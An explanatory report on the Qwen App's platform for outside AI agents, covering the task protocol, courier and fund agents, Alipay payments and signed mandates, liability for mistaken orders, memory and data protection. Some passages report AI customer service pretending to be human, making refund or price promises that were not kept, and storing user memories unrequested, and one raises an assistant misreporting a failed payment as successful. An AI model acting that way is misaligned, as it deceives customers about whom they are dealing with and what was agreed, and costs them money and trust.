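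`apiKey` is a kind of password that the assistant sends with each request. The courier's server uses it to check that the request comes from Alibaba, but it doesn't identify the customer. The `streaming` field indicates whether the agent can send its answer in pieces as it produces them, which lets the customer start reading before the answer is complete.

Suppose the customer asks to send a document to a client in Shanghai. The assistant wraps that sentence in a message and posts it to the address on the card. The courier's agent finds two clients in Shanghai and replies:

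```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "request-1",
  "result": {
    "id": "task-1",
    "contextId": "context-1",
    "kind": "task",
    "status": {"state": "input-required"},
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "artifactId": "question-1",
        "parts": [
          {"kind": "text", "text": "Is this for Ms Lin or Mr Zhou?"}
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The important value is `input-required`, which makes the assistant pass the customer's next message straight to the courier's agent without deciding again which agent should handle it. If the customer answers "Lin", the answer goes to the agent that asked the question. The `contextId` links the messages.

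A task can be in any of six states. The courier examples below are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `submitted` | The agent has accepted the task but not started | The booking request has arrived |
| `working` | The agent is processing it | The agent is calculating the price |
| `input-required` | The agent needs something from the user | Two addresses match |
| `completed` | The agent has finished | The courier has a booking |
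| `failed` | An error stopped the work | The booking system is down |
| `rejected` | The agent has ended the task, and the assistant takes the request back | The customer has asked for a restaurant |

The difference between `failed` and `rejected` matters when a customer changes the subject. If someone asks the courier's agent where to have dinner, the agent can reject the request and the main assistant can answer it. Without that option, each branded agent would have to improvise an answer or leave the question unanswered.

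The documented format is too limited to support everything Alibaba promised for the app. It carries plain text, whereas SF's agent displays cards. It has no dedicated field for an order or a payment, although developers can attach extra data to a message or declare extensions to the protocol. In both request methods in the guide, the assistant sends the first message and the agent replies, so an agent that reminds a customer about an expiring coupon would need another way to contact them. If the Qwen App uses A2A, it has probably added a good deal to the protocol.

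### Sending a parcel with SF Express

SF Express was among the first companies on the platform, and its agent is the best documented of the group. The detailed account, published on 中华网 on 11 August, reads like a company press release. It is a reasonable source for what SF built but contains no evidence of how often the agent gets a booking right.

SF already had an agent, AI Xiaofeng (AI小丰), in its own mini program, a small app that runs inside a larger one. It connected the agent's functions for sending and tracking parcels to Qwen, where the agent appears under SF's name. SF therefore did not have to set up a new assistant with its rules and prices. It also plans to offer the service on other AI platforms.

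A customer opens the agent and asks it to send a document to Shanghai, for example, or asks the price of sending something from Guangzhou to Beijing. The agent then has to work out the addresses. In 徐's example, the customer writes "Help me send a document to my Shanghai client", and the agent remembers whom the customer sends things to and can complete the request. China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) described this only as recalling a saved address.

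Couriers' apps have had address books for years, and looking up an entry is easy. It is harder for an agent to work out which entry "my Shanghai client" refers to. If the customer has sent ten parcels to one office in Shanghai, the agent can make a sensible guess. If the customer has two clients there, or the client moved last month, the agent should show the full address and ask. In its own account, SF doesn't mention memory. It describes an agent that helps the customer fill in the address through conversation, which might mean recalling an old address or asking for a new one.

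Next, the agent checks whether SF will carry the item. Checking before quoting a price can save the customer from waiting for a courier who then refuses an item such as a power bank. The check depends on the customer's description. If the customer writes only "a birthday present", the agent can't tell whether SF will accept the item, and the courier may still refuse it at pickup.

The agent then estimates the price and the delivery time. SF hasn't weighed the parcel yet, so the price may change at collection if the guess about its weight was wrong. A good confirmation card would make that clear.

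After ordering, the customer can change or cancel the booking in the same conversation. SF did not say how late changes can be made or whether a late cancellation costs anything. The agent should reply "cancelled" only after SF's booking system confirms it, because if the agent has only passed on the request, the customer could end up arguing with a driver.

Customers can track a parcel without looking up its twelve-digit number. They can give the agent the origin or destination city, the sender's or recipient's name, or the parcel's status, and it looks for a match. It returns a card with the parcel's latest stop and expected arrival time. The search has to be limited to parcels connected to the customer's own account, or anyone could track a stranger's deliveries by entering a name. SF's description of the agent doesn't mention this check.

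SF's agent books only SF's own service, but customers who want to compare couriers can use another agent in the same app. Internet Info Agency's *Qwen App Launches Cainiao AI Agent for Parcel Shipping* (2026) described an agent from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics business, that recommends a courier based on the item, the price the customer wants to pay and the collection time. If a customer asks to send clothes to Shanghai cheaply that day, it suggests an economy service and the cheapest courier. For a mattress going to Wuhan, it can suggest a company that specialises in large items. Cainiao's agent suits customers who mainly want a low price, while SF's is the better choice for those who have already decided to use SF.

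### Fund advice from Yingmi

Yingmi's agent, Qieman Xiaogu (且慢小顾), gives advice on investment funds, which is harder to check than a parcel booking. A customer can check the address on a booking in a few seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a fund was a sensible choice, and even a good recommendation can lose money.

The agent handles two kinds of request. One needs no information about the customer's existing investments. In 徐's example, a customer has spare money to put away for more than three years and asks which funds would suit. The agent filters and analyses funds to match the customer's needs. ITBear, in a commentary published the day after the launch, wrote that the agent also asks about the customer's goals and appetite for risk. It should ask, because someone investing for "more than three years" could be saving for a deposit on a flat or for a distant retirement.

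The other kind of request uses the customer's real holdings, which the agent can read once the customer gives permission. It looks for problems such as funds that duplicate one another and too much money in one area, then suggests changes. An invented portfolio shows why this is useful:

| Fund | Amount (yuan) | Share in technology companies | Money in technology (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth fund | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
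| Innovation fund | 30,000 | 60% | 18,000 |
| Balanced fund | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 44% | 44,000 |

The customer owns three funds, but 44% of the money depends on technology companies, and the first two funds may own many of the same shares. The money is therefore less spread out than the customer might reasonably believe. Ordinary code can calculate the percentage, as it can the total of a KFC order, and the language model can then explain the result and ask whether the customer intended it.

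The answer depends on which accounts the agent can see. If this customer also had 100,000 yuan in a bank deposit, technology would make up 22% of their savings, and the advice to sell might be wrong. 徐 mentioned holdings in accounts the user has authorised but didn't specify whether these include accounts at other companies. A careful agent would ask about money held elsewhere before recommending a change.

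Yingmi also has an interest in what its agent recommends, unlike SF when it answers a question about delivery times, because a fund platform may earn more from some recommendations than others. A customer reading a friendly conversation has little chance of noticing this. None of the reports accuses Yingmi of biased advice, but they don't describe an independent check of its recommendations either. 徐 describes the agent only as giving advice, but ITBear listed investing among the things users could complete in Qwen without switching apps. It did not describe how a customer would buy a fund there.

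Both companies benefit from having their own agent, for different reasons. SF's agent mostly needs to collect facts in the right order, and a well-designed skill could probably do much of that. Yingmi's has to decide which questions to ask, interpret the answers and sometimes talk a customer out of an idea. A fund company would understandably want to write the rules for those decisions itself.

### Skills for AI glasses

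Alibaba sells Qwen AI Glasses, which can record what the wearer sees and give access to Qwen App services, according to Alibaba's *A leading ecosystem-level AI assistant in China*. Through the open platform, any developer can add functions to the glasses by supplying a skill, and companies in a particular industry can arrange a customised version.

Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 11)* (2026) reported that outside developers could build agents for phones, PCs and smart glasses. 徐, whose account is more specific, mentions only skills and industry customisation for the glasses. The branded agents with their own conversation spaces are in the app.

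Developers can write a skill for the glasses in everyday language. In Alibaba's example, a skill called "What's around me?" uses the camera to warn people with impaired vision of obstacles such as doorsteps and stairs. This use is appealing but demanding, because a warning about a stair is useless once the wearer has reached it. The launch reports don't give the skill's accuracy or response time, so the example isn't enough reason to rely on it in place of a cane.

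### The August partners

The launch reports name twelve outside services, and 财经网's *千问开放平台上线，覆盖APP、PC、眼镜三端，支持AI智能体接入* (2026) gives the same list as 徐.

| Service | Business |
|---|---|
| SF Express (顺丰速运) | Courier |
| FlashEx (闪送) | Fast courier within a city |
| Kuaidi100 Guobao (快递100果宝) | Parcel tracking and shipping |
| Ziroom (自如租房) | Home rental |
| Swan Daojia Ebao (天鹅到家鹅宝) | Cleaning and other household services |
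| Yingmi Qieman Xiaogu (盈米基金且慢小顾) | Investment funds |
| Hello car rental (哈啰租车) | Car hire |
| Dudu Bus (嘟嘟巴士) | Bus travel |
| VariFlight (飞常准) | Flight information |
| Caiyun Weather (彩云天气) | Weather forecasts |
| Midea Meiju (美的美居) | Household appliances |
| Lenovo Lexiang (联想乐享) | Computers and electronics |

Several of these names, such as Ebao and Guobao, refer to assistants with their own personas, which suggests that some partners, like SF, brought agents they already had. Alibaba connected three of its own services at the same time: Cainiao, Quark's file storage and Quark's document scanner.

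The list is probably incomplete. It ends with 等 ("and others"), and Alibaba described partners in more than ten fields, while the twelve listed services cover ten at most because three of them deal with parcels. ITBear also named the property company Beike as a partner, and its hands-on article described using Beike's agent. If that is right, at least thirteen outside companies had connected agents within a day of the launch.

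The platform's more ambitious services were not yet available. 徐 gave the example of a "rental calendar", which a rental company could use to help tenants with cleaning, repairs, renewing a lease and moving out at the right times. Alibaba had promised such unprompted help in June, but was still presenting it as something partners could explore in future.

### What became of KFC, Luckin, Mixue and China Eastern

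None of the four companies that featured in the June announcement appears on the August list. Their last reported status is as follows.

| Company | Last reported service in the app | Date of report | Own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFC | Pickup orders through a skill | June 2026 | In testing in June |
| Luckin Coffee | Pickup orders through a skill | June 2026 | In testing in June |
| China Eastern Airlines | Skill, extent unclear | June 2026 | In testing in June |
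| Mixue | Pickup orders through a skill | July 2026 | In testing in June |

There are no reports that any of the June brands has left or launched an agent, so they most likely still use skills. If KFC's agent had been ready on 10 August, Alibaba would have had good reason to put it at the top of the list, since far more people eat at KFC than use a fund adviser. The list might also have covered only companies that joined through the new platform, in which case the June brands could have launched agents separately without appearing on it, though it would be odd to do so without publicity.

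Restaurants may also have less reason to hurry to run their own agents. Several of the August partners have to ask customers a string of questions, such as where they want to live or how much risk they can bear. Someone buying an iced lemonade has to choose a size, a sugar level and a store. Qwen can ask about those through a skill, so the drinks company doesn't have to run an assistant. An agent would become more valuable to KFC or Luckin if it could send the reminders and personal offers that Alibaba described in June.

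### How many agents are connected

Alibaba has not given a total for outside agents. The "dozens of integrated agents" in its June statement were Alibaba's own. After Alibaba published its quarterly results on 19 November, 程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that the Qwen App offered personalised assistants in more than 20 service areas, including shopping, local services, travel, work and study.

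The difference between the November figure and the "more than ten" fields of August doesn't show that the platform doubled in size. The August figure described the first group of partners, while the November one covers the whole app, including services that Alibaba runs itself. One area could also contain any number of agents. The firmest figure for outside companies therefore remains the twelve named at the launch, or thirteen with Beike.

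## How orders are paid for and who answers for mistakes

When a customer buys lunch through the Qwen App, Alipay processes the payment. Alipay belongs to Ant Group, a financial-technology company affiliated with Alibaba. Alipay's AI Pay service lets people approve a purchase without leaving the conversation. Alibaba added AI Pay to the app on 15 January 2026, at first only for Taobao's instant delivery. Wu Jia, an Alibaba vice-president, demonstrated it by ordering 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. Customers who found other products through Qwen still had to go to Taobao to buy them.

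Payment in the conversation then spread to cinema tickets, in a test in February, and later to outside companies such as KFC.

### From the linked account to the receipt

A pickup order can involve three accounts: the customer's Qwen account, the Alipay account used to pay, and the KFC membership that holds the coupons. *通义用户服务协议* (2025), the user agreement for the app's predecessor, Tongyi, let people sign in with a phone number or through Taobao or Alipay. Those who used Taobao or Alipay needed an account there registered under their real name. Signing in this way identifies the customer, but the customer should separately give permission to spend money.

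Ke wrote that Qwen applies membership discounts at KFC, so it must link to the customer's membership somehow, but Alibaba has not described how a customer sets this up. Other companies also have difficulty linking accounts. Alipay's *Exploration and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026), slides for the web-standards body W3C, lists separate account systems among the main obstacles to connecting agents.

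The cinema test is the best-documented example of the later steps. *一句话可实现推荐、购票、选座,千问APP开始接入大麦* (勃潺, 2026) reports that a customer could ask for two back-row tickets for about eight in the evening on a film's opening day. Qwen chose a nearby cinema, a showing and the seats, and the customer could change the details on an editing page. After confirming, the customer paid and received the ticket-collection code in the conversation.

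For the KFC meal, the payment would probably run as follows. This sequence is an inference from how online payments usually work.

1. KFC's system creates an unpaid order and returns an order number and the amount, 57 yuan.
2. Qwen shows the amount, and the customer approves the payment.
3. Alipay takes 57 yuan from the customer and notifies KFC.
4. KFC sends the order to the kitchen and returns a pickup code.
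5. Qwen displays the code and the receipt.
6. Alipay pays KFC, probably in a batch with other sales.

KFC should wait for Alipay to confirm the payment before it starts cooking, because an assistant could report a failed payment as successful. The customer needs to know the status of both the payment and the order, because the store could still reject the order if it has run out of chicken, even after 57 yuan has left the customer's account. Qwen would then have to show a cancelled order and a pending refund.

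### Whether Qwen can buy without asking

In its January announcement, Alibaba said payment would require "explicit user confirmation", but did not specify whether that meant a tap, a password or a face scan, or mention a spending limit. In May, Alipay launched AI Wallet, a page in its own app where people can manage agents' tasks before and during payment and review their spending afterwards.

The protocol behind these payments, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol (ACT), does allow purchases without the customer approving each one. ACT is a set of shared rules for assistants, shops and payment services, and the Qwen App was the first platform to adopt it, according to The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China*. It has two modes. With instant payment, the customer confirms each purchase. With delegated authorisation, the customer sets conditions in advance,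 such as a spending limit, order times and preferred merchants, and the assistant buys when a purchase meets them.

Alibaba's descriptions of the Qwen App match instant payment. Delegation is available in the Taobao app, according to The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao*. For example, a customer can ask Taobao's shopping assistant to buy leggings at a target price. Alipay creates a permission covering only that purchase, and the customer passes an identity check. The assistant then watches the price and places the order when it falls to the target. Because each permission covers a single purchase, a faulty assistant might buy the wrong leggings but shouldn't be able to keep buying them. The feature uses a Qwen model, but this doesn't show that the Qwen App can buy on its own.

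Alipay also has a version of AI Pay for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run themselves. According to bne IntelliNews' *China's Alipay launches AI Pay for autonomous agents* (2026), users switch it on with a voice command and an identity check. They then state a need, confirm the order and authorise payment. The Qwen App may use similar checks, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed this.

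Alipay says AI Pay passed 100 million users in February and had handled 300 million transactions by 26 May, so the average user had made at most three payments with it. The total includes payments made through Luckin's own apps, smart glasses and other assistants as well as Qwen.

### Proving what the customer agreed to

Suppose KFC receives a request for one sharing box at 57 yuan. Even if KFC knows that the request came from Qwen, it can't tell whether the customer saw the meal and the price and agreed to them. If the customer later denies agreeing, KFC has to rely on Alibaba's records. The documentation for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, attributes this problem to payment systems that assume a person is buying directly through a trusted screen, which leaves liability unclear when an agent buys instead.

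AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are records of what the customer approved. The customer's device digitally signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record. AP2 also uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash.

Google's *使用 AP2 和 UCP 保护智能体商务*, a tutorial for developers, uses version 0.2 of AP2 to build an agent that buys cinema tickets. Applied to the KFC meal, the steps would be:

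1. KFC signs the order, including the items and the total, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the signature against KFC's published key.
3. The customer approves on a trusted device, which signs a checkout mandate for KFC and a payment mandate for the payment company.
4. KFC checks the customer's signature and confirms that the order inside the checkout mandate carries its own signature.
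5. The payment company checks the payment mandate and moves the money.

Before signing, the two mandates might contain the following. The field names come from the tutorial and the values are invented.

```json
{
  "checkout_mandate": {
    "checkout_jwt": "(the order, signed by KFC)",
    "checkout_hash": "q7Zx...",
    "iat": 1781236680,
    "exp": 1781237280
  },
  "payment_mandate": {
    "transaction_id": "q7Zx...",
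    "payee": {"id": "kfc-cn", "name": "KFC"},
    "payment_amount": {"amount": 5700, "currency": "CNY"},
    "payment_instrument": {"id": "instr_1", "type": "card"},
    "iat": 1781236680,
    "exp": 1781237280
  }
}
```

The amount is in fen, or hundredths of a yuan. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, here 11:58 and 12:08 in Shanghai. The ten-minute gap matches the tutorial. Both mandates contain the same hash, which ties the payment to a particular basket.

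If KFC raised the price to 65 yuan after signing, its signature would no longer match the order. If the agent swapped the sharing box for two wrap meals, the hash would change and the customer's approval would not cover the new basket. A coupon that expires at noon also causes less trouble, because KFC committed to 57 yuan when it signed the order at 11:58.

If Qwen held the customer's key and could use it freely, the signature would prove only that Qwen had signed, not that the customer had approved the order. In Google's demonstration, the agent asks the user a yes-or-no question and then signs with a key on the same computer. According to the tutorial, a real service would ask for approval on a trusted device, for example with a fingerprint.

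Mandates also don't protect customers who approve an order without reading the address. If the order is for the wrong store, they have still signed for it.

### Alipay's and Ant's protocols

ACT is the Alipay protocol closest to AP2. Alipay launched it in January with partners including the Qwen App and Taobao's instant delivery. A merchant can connect once and reach several assistants. The published descriptions don't specify what proof of the customer's approval a merchant receives. KFC, for example, might get a signed record like AP2's, or only a notice that the customer has paid.

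Agent Hub Access (AHA) connects assistants on phones, cars and glasses to agents at Alipay. In Alipay's slides, the assistant looks for a suitable service in the background, then passes the customer to that service to complete the task. AHA works over a secure connection using A2A, the protocol Alibaba Cloud supports for outside agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Alipay Unveils Full-Stack Agentic Commerce Infrastructure in China* names Qwen among more than twenty partners, in a list of device makers, carmakers and model developers. "Qwen" there could mean the models rather than the app, so the article doesn't establish that the app uses AHA.

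Ant's ASL protocol covers permissions when one agent passes work to another. BestHub's *How Ant Group’s ASL Protocol Bridges the Trust Gap in Multi‑Agent Collaboration* explains that the second agent always receives narrower permissions than the first, and that each step produces a receipt that someone can check later. For example, an agent allowed to pay one parking fee couldn't authorize another agent to pay for a car wash.

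Outside China, Ant International offers digital wallets the Agentic Mobile Protocol (AMP) through its Alipay+ network. It published AMP as open source on 28 April 2026, according to Alipay+'s *Cross-border payments and AI-powered digitisation solutions*. AMP gives agents more freedom than the Qwen App appears to. According to Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, a user links an agent to a wallet once, sets limits on what the agent can spend and where, and signs in with a passkey, a secret key stored on the device. Later payments within those limits go through automatically.

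Alipay offers A2M for digital goods payments. The seller's server responds to an agent's request with 402, the web's standard code for "payment required", and the agent passes this response to an Alipay skill that makes the payment.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Known use in the Qwen App |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Orders and payments between assistants and merchants | Yes, since 15 January 2026 |
| AHA | Connecting assistants to Alipay's agents | Qwen is a partner, but use in the app is unconfirmed |
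| ASL | Permissions and receipts between agents | Unconfirmed |
| AMP | Automatic payments from digital wallets | No evidence |
| A2M | Agents buying digital material | No evidence |
| AP2 | Signed proof of the customer's approval | No evidence |

Ant International is also working with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which the cinema agent uses to find merchants and create orders (Ant International, 2026). Ant International is a separate business from the one that handles Qwen's payments, so this work doesn't connect the Qwen App to Google's protocols.

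### An order at the wrong store

Suppose a customer at work asks for a KFC meal nearby and Qwen orders it from a branch near the customer's home. If the customer notices before paying, Qwen can change the store. After payment, KFC has to accept the cancellation before Alipay returns the 57 yuan. The customer should also get the 8-yuan coupon back, but that may be difficult if it has expired.

A customer who discovers the mistake at the counter has a harder time getting a refund, because the other branch has already cooked the food. Bne IntelliNews reports that users of OpenClaw-type agents can cancel "at any point", but once the food is cooked, a refund depends on KFC's goodwill or on who caused the mistake. The allocation of responsibility below is a reasonable starting point, not an established legal rule.

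| Cause | Most useful evidence | Who should probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approved a screen with the wrong address on it | The screen | The customer |
| The screen showed the right store, but Qwen sent KFC the wrong store number | The screen and the message to KFC | Alibaba |
| KFC's system gave Qwen the wrong address for the store | KFC's reply to Qwen | KFC |
| The screen showed no address | The screen | Whoever designed the screen |

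A signed order would help separate these cases if it included the store. Without one, the customer would need a screenshot or the cooperation of companies that might be at fault.

The customer would probably complain to Qwen first, since the whole purchase happened there. Recent disputes with AI customer service suggest that this could be frustrating. *态度很好的AI客服说了不算* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster (央视网), describes the closest case, in which a courier delivered a takeaway wrongly in June. The customer, a Mr Wu from Henan, reached a human employee but stepped away during the negotiation. When he returned, the AI had replaced the employee and asked him to describe the problem again. He demanded a full refund and ten 10-yuan coupons, and the AI promised to deliver them within 24 hours. Judging by the headline, the promise was not kept.

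每日经济新闻's *59.9元/斤的螃蟹买2斤少给1斤，AI客服：退款10元* (2026) describes a customer who paid for two jin (1 kg) of crab at 59.9 yuan per jin and received half. The seller's AI offered a 10-yuan refund. When the customer asked for a human, another AI answered, pretending to be human. The article also reports that Chinese consumer associations received 985,900 complaints in the first half of 2026, 26.79% of them about after-sales service. That category covers far more than AI, so it doesn't measure how often AI service fails.

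Alibaba has also worked on an agent that complains on the customer's behalf. In October, 澎湃新闻's *千问升级个人AI助理，即将推出“千问Go”* (2026) reported that Qianwen Go, then close to release, had obtained 70 yuan for one user's delayed flight and a 52-yuan price-protection refund from Taobao for another. The agent could be useful in a claim against an airline, but a customer complaining about Qwen's own mistake would be relying on Alibaba's agent to make a case against Alibaba.

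### What the terms and the law assign

The Tongyi agreement leaves much of the risk with the user. When the app uses an outside company's service, that company is responsible for the result, and the operator disclaims liability for disputes over it. Users also have to follow the outside company's terms, so KFC's cancellation rules would still apply to a meal ordered through Qwen. Users are responsible for everything done under their accounts unless the operator is at fault, an exception that would matter if Qwen sent KFC the wrong store number. Either side can take an unresolved dispute to court in Shanghai, where the operator is based, but few people would sue over an order as small as a 57-yuan lunch.

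These terms took effect on 28 March 2025, before the app could order food, and may have changed since. China's Civil Code and consumer protection law invalidate standard clauses that unreasonably excuse a business from liability.

Under China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a contract normally forms when the customer successfully submits an order, and sellers must let customers correct input errors before then. A confirmation screen with the store's address would help meet this requirement. The law also holds parties to contracts they make through automated systems. KFC could therefore argue that a customer can't disown an order just because Qwen placed it. The customer could reply that Alibaba runs the system and should answer for its errors.

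The law's payment rules are less helpful here. A payment provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer was at fault, but in the wrong-store case the customer authorised the 57 yuan payment to KFC. The consumer protection law's seven-day right to return online purchases doesn't help either, because it excludes perishable goods.

More specific guidance exists for AI that works for the seller. A national standard on customer service took effect on 1 September 2026, and 中国水运网's *整治AI客服“已读乱回”“新国标”9月实施* (2026) presents it as a response to AI that gives irrelevant answers and to apps that hide the option to reach a human. 华龙网's *女子信AI客服买电压力锅却“货不对板”！9月起AI客服“已读乱回”，企业将担全责* (2026) reports on a woman who bought a pressure cooker on an AI's advice, and its headline goes further, saying companies will be fully responsible for such answers. This may overstate the standard's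 legal force, since many Chinese national standards are recommendations.

In one of the China Consumers Association's model cases for 2026, a car seller's AI told a buyer that 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees, according to People's Daily Online's *AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* (2026). The sales staff then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. People's Daily's *退换货遇隐形门槛 涉AI投诉逐渐增多* (2026) reported that complaints about AI shopping guides also appeared in data from November's Double 11 sales.

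These cases apply more directly to branded agents than to assistants acting for the buyer, and none of them settles who pays when such an assistant gets an order wrong. If KFC's own agent promised a discount, KFC would be in much the same position as the car seller. If Qwen promised the discount while using KFC's skill, KFC could say it never made the offer, and the customer would first have to establish whether the mistake came from KFC's data or from Qwen.

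## How memory, personal data and outside code are controlled

An assistant's memory is the information about a user that it stores and uses in later conversations. Qwen needs it so that a customer who has said they don't eat spicy food doesn't have to repeat it with every order. But memory can also reveal where someone works or what illness they have.

山上 (2026), in *Personal Agent，千问拿到新赛点*, reported that the Qwen team announced a "Personal Agent" built on a lifelong record of each user at Alibaba's cloud conference on 22 September 2026. According to the team, 62% of users' questions get a better answer when the model draws on longer-term context or a profile of the user. For example, the right answer to a question about cold medicine depends on the person's age and medical history. The 62% figure comes from Alibaba itself, and its meaning depends on who judged the answers.

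### Two sets of memories

ITBear expects memory on the platform to form in two layers. Qwen would hold a user's long-term preferences and habits, while each company's agent would hold the history of its own service. This is a commentator's interpretation, and Alibaba has not documented such a design, but it fits the way companies connect. KFC has to keep records of its orders with or without Qwen. Qwen handles requests for many companies, so it could learn from a conversation about holidays that a customer has a dog, then use that in a search for a flat.

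How much a company learns about a Qwen user depends on how it connects to the app. KFC wouldn't find out through its skill why Qwen avoided the spicy burger, but it would see whatever the customer mentioned to a branded agent. It is unclear from the launch reports whether Qwen also gives the agent a summary of the user's stored information. If it does, a courier's agent could have someone's home address the first time they open it. Otherwise, users have to give their details to each company themselves.

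Separate records also make it harder to delete or correct data. Getting Qwen to forget a customer's KFC orders doesn't delete them from KFC's systems. If a customer moves house and tells only Qwen, SF's agent may keep suggesting the old address for collections.

Meanwhile, Alibaba has let the assistant read more data from the group's own services. 网易智能's *千问与夸克网盘打通 网盘成AI可调用的个人知识库* (2026) reported on 28 September that users could let the Qwen App search and read their files in Quark, Alibaba's cloud storage service. The app can turn those files into revision aids, work summaries or photo collections.

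IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026) reported on 25 October that Qwen Go, the personal assistant that had obtained refunds for users, could also build small apps. With the user's permission, it draws on their data in Taobao, Amap, Quark and the ticketing service Damai. In one example, it turns old Damai orders into an album of ticket stubs. The feature was open by invitation only. Users can share the apps they build, so Alibaba needs to make sure that someone who receives the album can't also open the order records used to make it.

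### Memories nobody asked for

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper described in 爱范儿's *你的 AI 正在偷偷记住你，这个办法帮你提防它* (2026), measures what ChatGPT remembers about its users. Eighty people used their rights under European data law to obtain their ChatGPT records, which contained 1,058 conversations and 2,050 stored memories.

The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the memories, or 4.1%. ChatGPT had stored the other 96% because it classed them as useful for later conversations. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7%, or roughly 140, contained specially protected data, mostly about health.

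A search for specific words misses requests phrased in other ways, so the true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher. The study also covers only 80 people, all using ChatGPT, and Qwen may store more or less. Still, the study is a good reason to ask what an assistant stores in the first place, because a page for deleting memories helps only the users who visit it.

### What Luckin's queue warning would need

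In Alibaba's June example, a Luckin agent warns a customer about the midday queue and suggests ordering early. The agent has to decide to send this message before the customer has asked for anything. Alibaba has not described the data behind this example, so the table is inferred from the task.

| Information | Who probably has it | Could the warning work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer usually orders | Luckin, from past orders | No |
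| Which store they usually use | Luckin, from past orders | Only with a current location |
| Where they are now | The phone, and Qwen if the user allows it | Yes, with more unwanted warnings |
| How busy the store will be | Luckin | No |
| Permission to interrupt | The phone's settings and the Qwen App | No |

Luckin could therefore send a fairly good warning without knowing where anyone is. If a customer buys coffee near the office on three working days out of five, an agent that sends a warning every working day would be wrong twice a week. With the customer's location, it could skip the warning when they are across the city, but it would have to check that location every day, including days when they don't want coffee. It would be simpler to ask the customer which days they want the warning.

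Customers should also be able to choose which services can interrupt them. A phone's notification setting usually covers a whole app, and someone who wants to know when a courier is arriving may not want messages from a coffee chain like Luckin. Luckin benefits from an early order even when the queue is short, and customers can't easily check the queue forecast in advance. If the message included an expected wait, such as 20 minutes, they could at least compare it with the queue they found.

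### Consent, sharing and deletion

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows a company to use a person's information without consent when it needs it to carry out a contract with that person. KFC needs to know what a customer ordered and when to prepare it, but not what else the customer asked Qwen that week.

If Qwen shared that wider history with KFC for KFC's own use, the law would generally require separate consent, meaning that the user agrees to that particular sharing and not just to the app's general terms. The user would have to be able to see who was receiving the information, what kinds of information it was and how the recipient would use it. Sensitive information also requires separate consent. It includes health, financial accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. Luckin's location checks and Yingmi's access to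 fund holdings would probably both involve sensitive information.

The law also requires a company that uses automated decisions to send personalised marketing to offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If the queue warning counts as marketing, which seems likely when it comes from the shop selling the coffee, the customer must have one of these options.

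Alibaba's *千问产品儿童个人信息保护规则* (2025), the Qwen rules on children's data, apply to users under 14 and supplement the general privacy policy. They took effect on 18 November 2025.

| Subject | Alibaba's rule for children's data |
|---|---|
| Consent | A guardian must agree, and must agree again to any use beyond the stated scope |
| Sharing | Alibaba assesses whether the outside company needs the data, and obtains consent or confirms that the other company has it |
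| Retention | Only as long as the purpose requires, unless the law requires longer |
| Deletion | Grounds include improper use, withdrawn consent and a closed account |

Most of this closely follows the law, but the handling of consent is weak. The rules treat a parent who uploads a child's photo as having agreed to Alibaba's collection and use of it, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement for separate consent. A parent making a funny birthday card may not realise that they are also agreeing to a data policy.

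The rules also require contractors to delete children's data when their work for Alibaba ends, and forbid them from subcontracting that work. KFC is a seller with its own customers and its own reasons to keep records, so it may not count as a contractor. A parent who wants a child's data removed might have to ask both Alibaba and KFC.

Some of the most important terms may appear in pop-up notices. The privacy policy for Qwen Zhixue (2025), Alibaba's separate learning app, gives notices about particular functions the same force as the policy. If the Qwen App works the same way, the notice shown when a user connects a courier's agent is also part of the terms, and is worth reading more closely than users usually will.

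### Conversations as training data

Memory affects one user's later conversations, but a company can also use conversations to train models for all users. 唐静怡 (2026) compared six Chinese assistants on an iPhone in late May in *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？*, an article for the newspaper group 南方都市报.

| Assistant | Used conversations for training by default | How a user could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | No | Leave the setting off |
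| Doubao | Yes | Switch in the settings |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Switch in the settings |
| Qwen | Yes | Contact the company |
| Kimi | Yes | No option |
| Wenxin | Yes | No option |

Chinese guidance recommends letting users refuse within four taps of the main screen. Qwen did not meet this recommendation in May, though Alibaba may have added a switch since. The data protection law also requires a convenient way to withdraw consent, and writing to a company is much less convenient than using a switch.

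Alibaba would probably defend itself by citing how it prepares the data. The Tongyi agreement, which covered the app's predecessor, allowed the operator to use conversations to develop its services after encrypting them and removing identifying details, provided that nobody could identify a particular person again. Chinese law still covers de-identified data, which someone could link back to a person with additional information. It exempts only anonymised data, which nobody can link back.

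The agreement uses the word for de-identification but describes something closer to anonymisation, which is a stricter standard. Conversations are difficult to anonymise because the details can identify the writer even after the name is deleted, as in "I'm the only vet in our village and I've just had surgery".

### What closed on 15 July

On 4 July 2026, Qwen and ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, both announced that they would end the features that let users create their own agents. These user-made agents were different from the company-run agents Alibaba had begun testing in June. From 15 July, users could no longer create agents, and existing ones stopped working. TechNode reported that users could still view their agents' settings and conversations for a while and save them as screenshots or text. After 15 October, the data would no longer be recoverable.

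TechNode reported no explanation from either company, but noted that the features closed on the day China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect. Two rivals are unlikely to have picked that date by chance, so the measures probably explain the timing.

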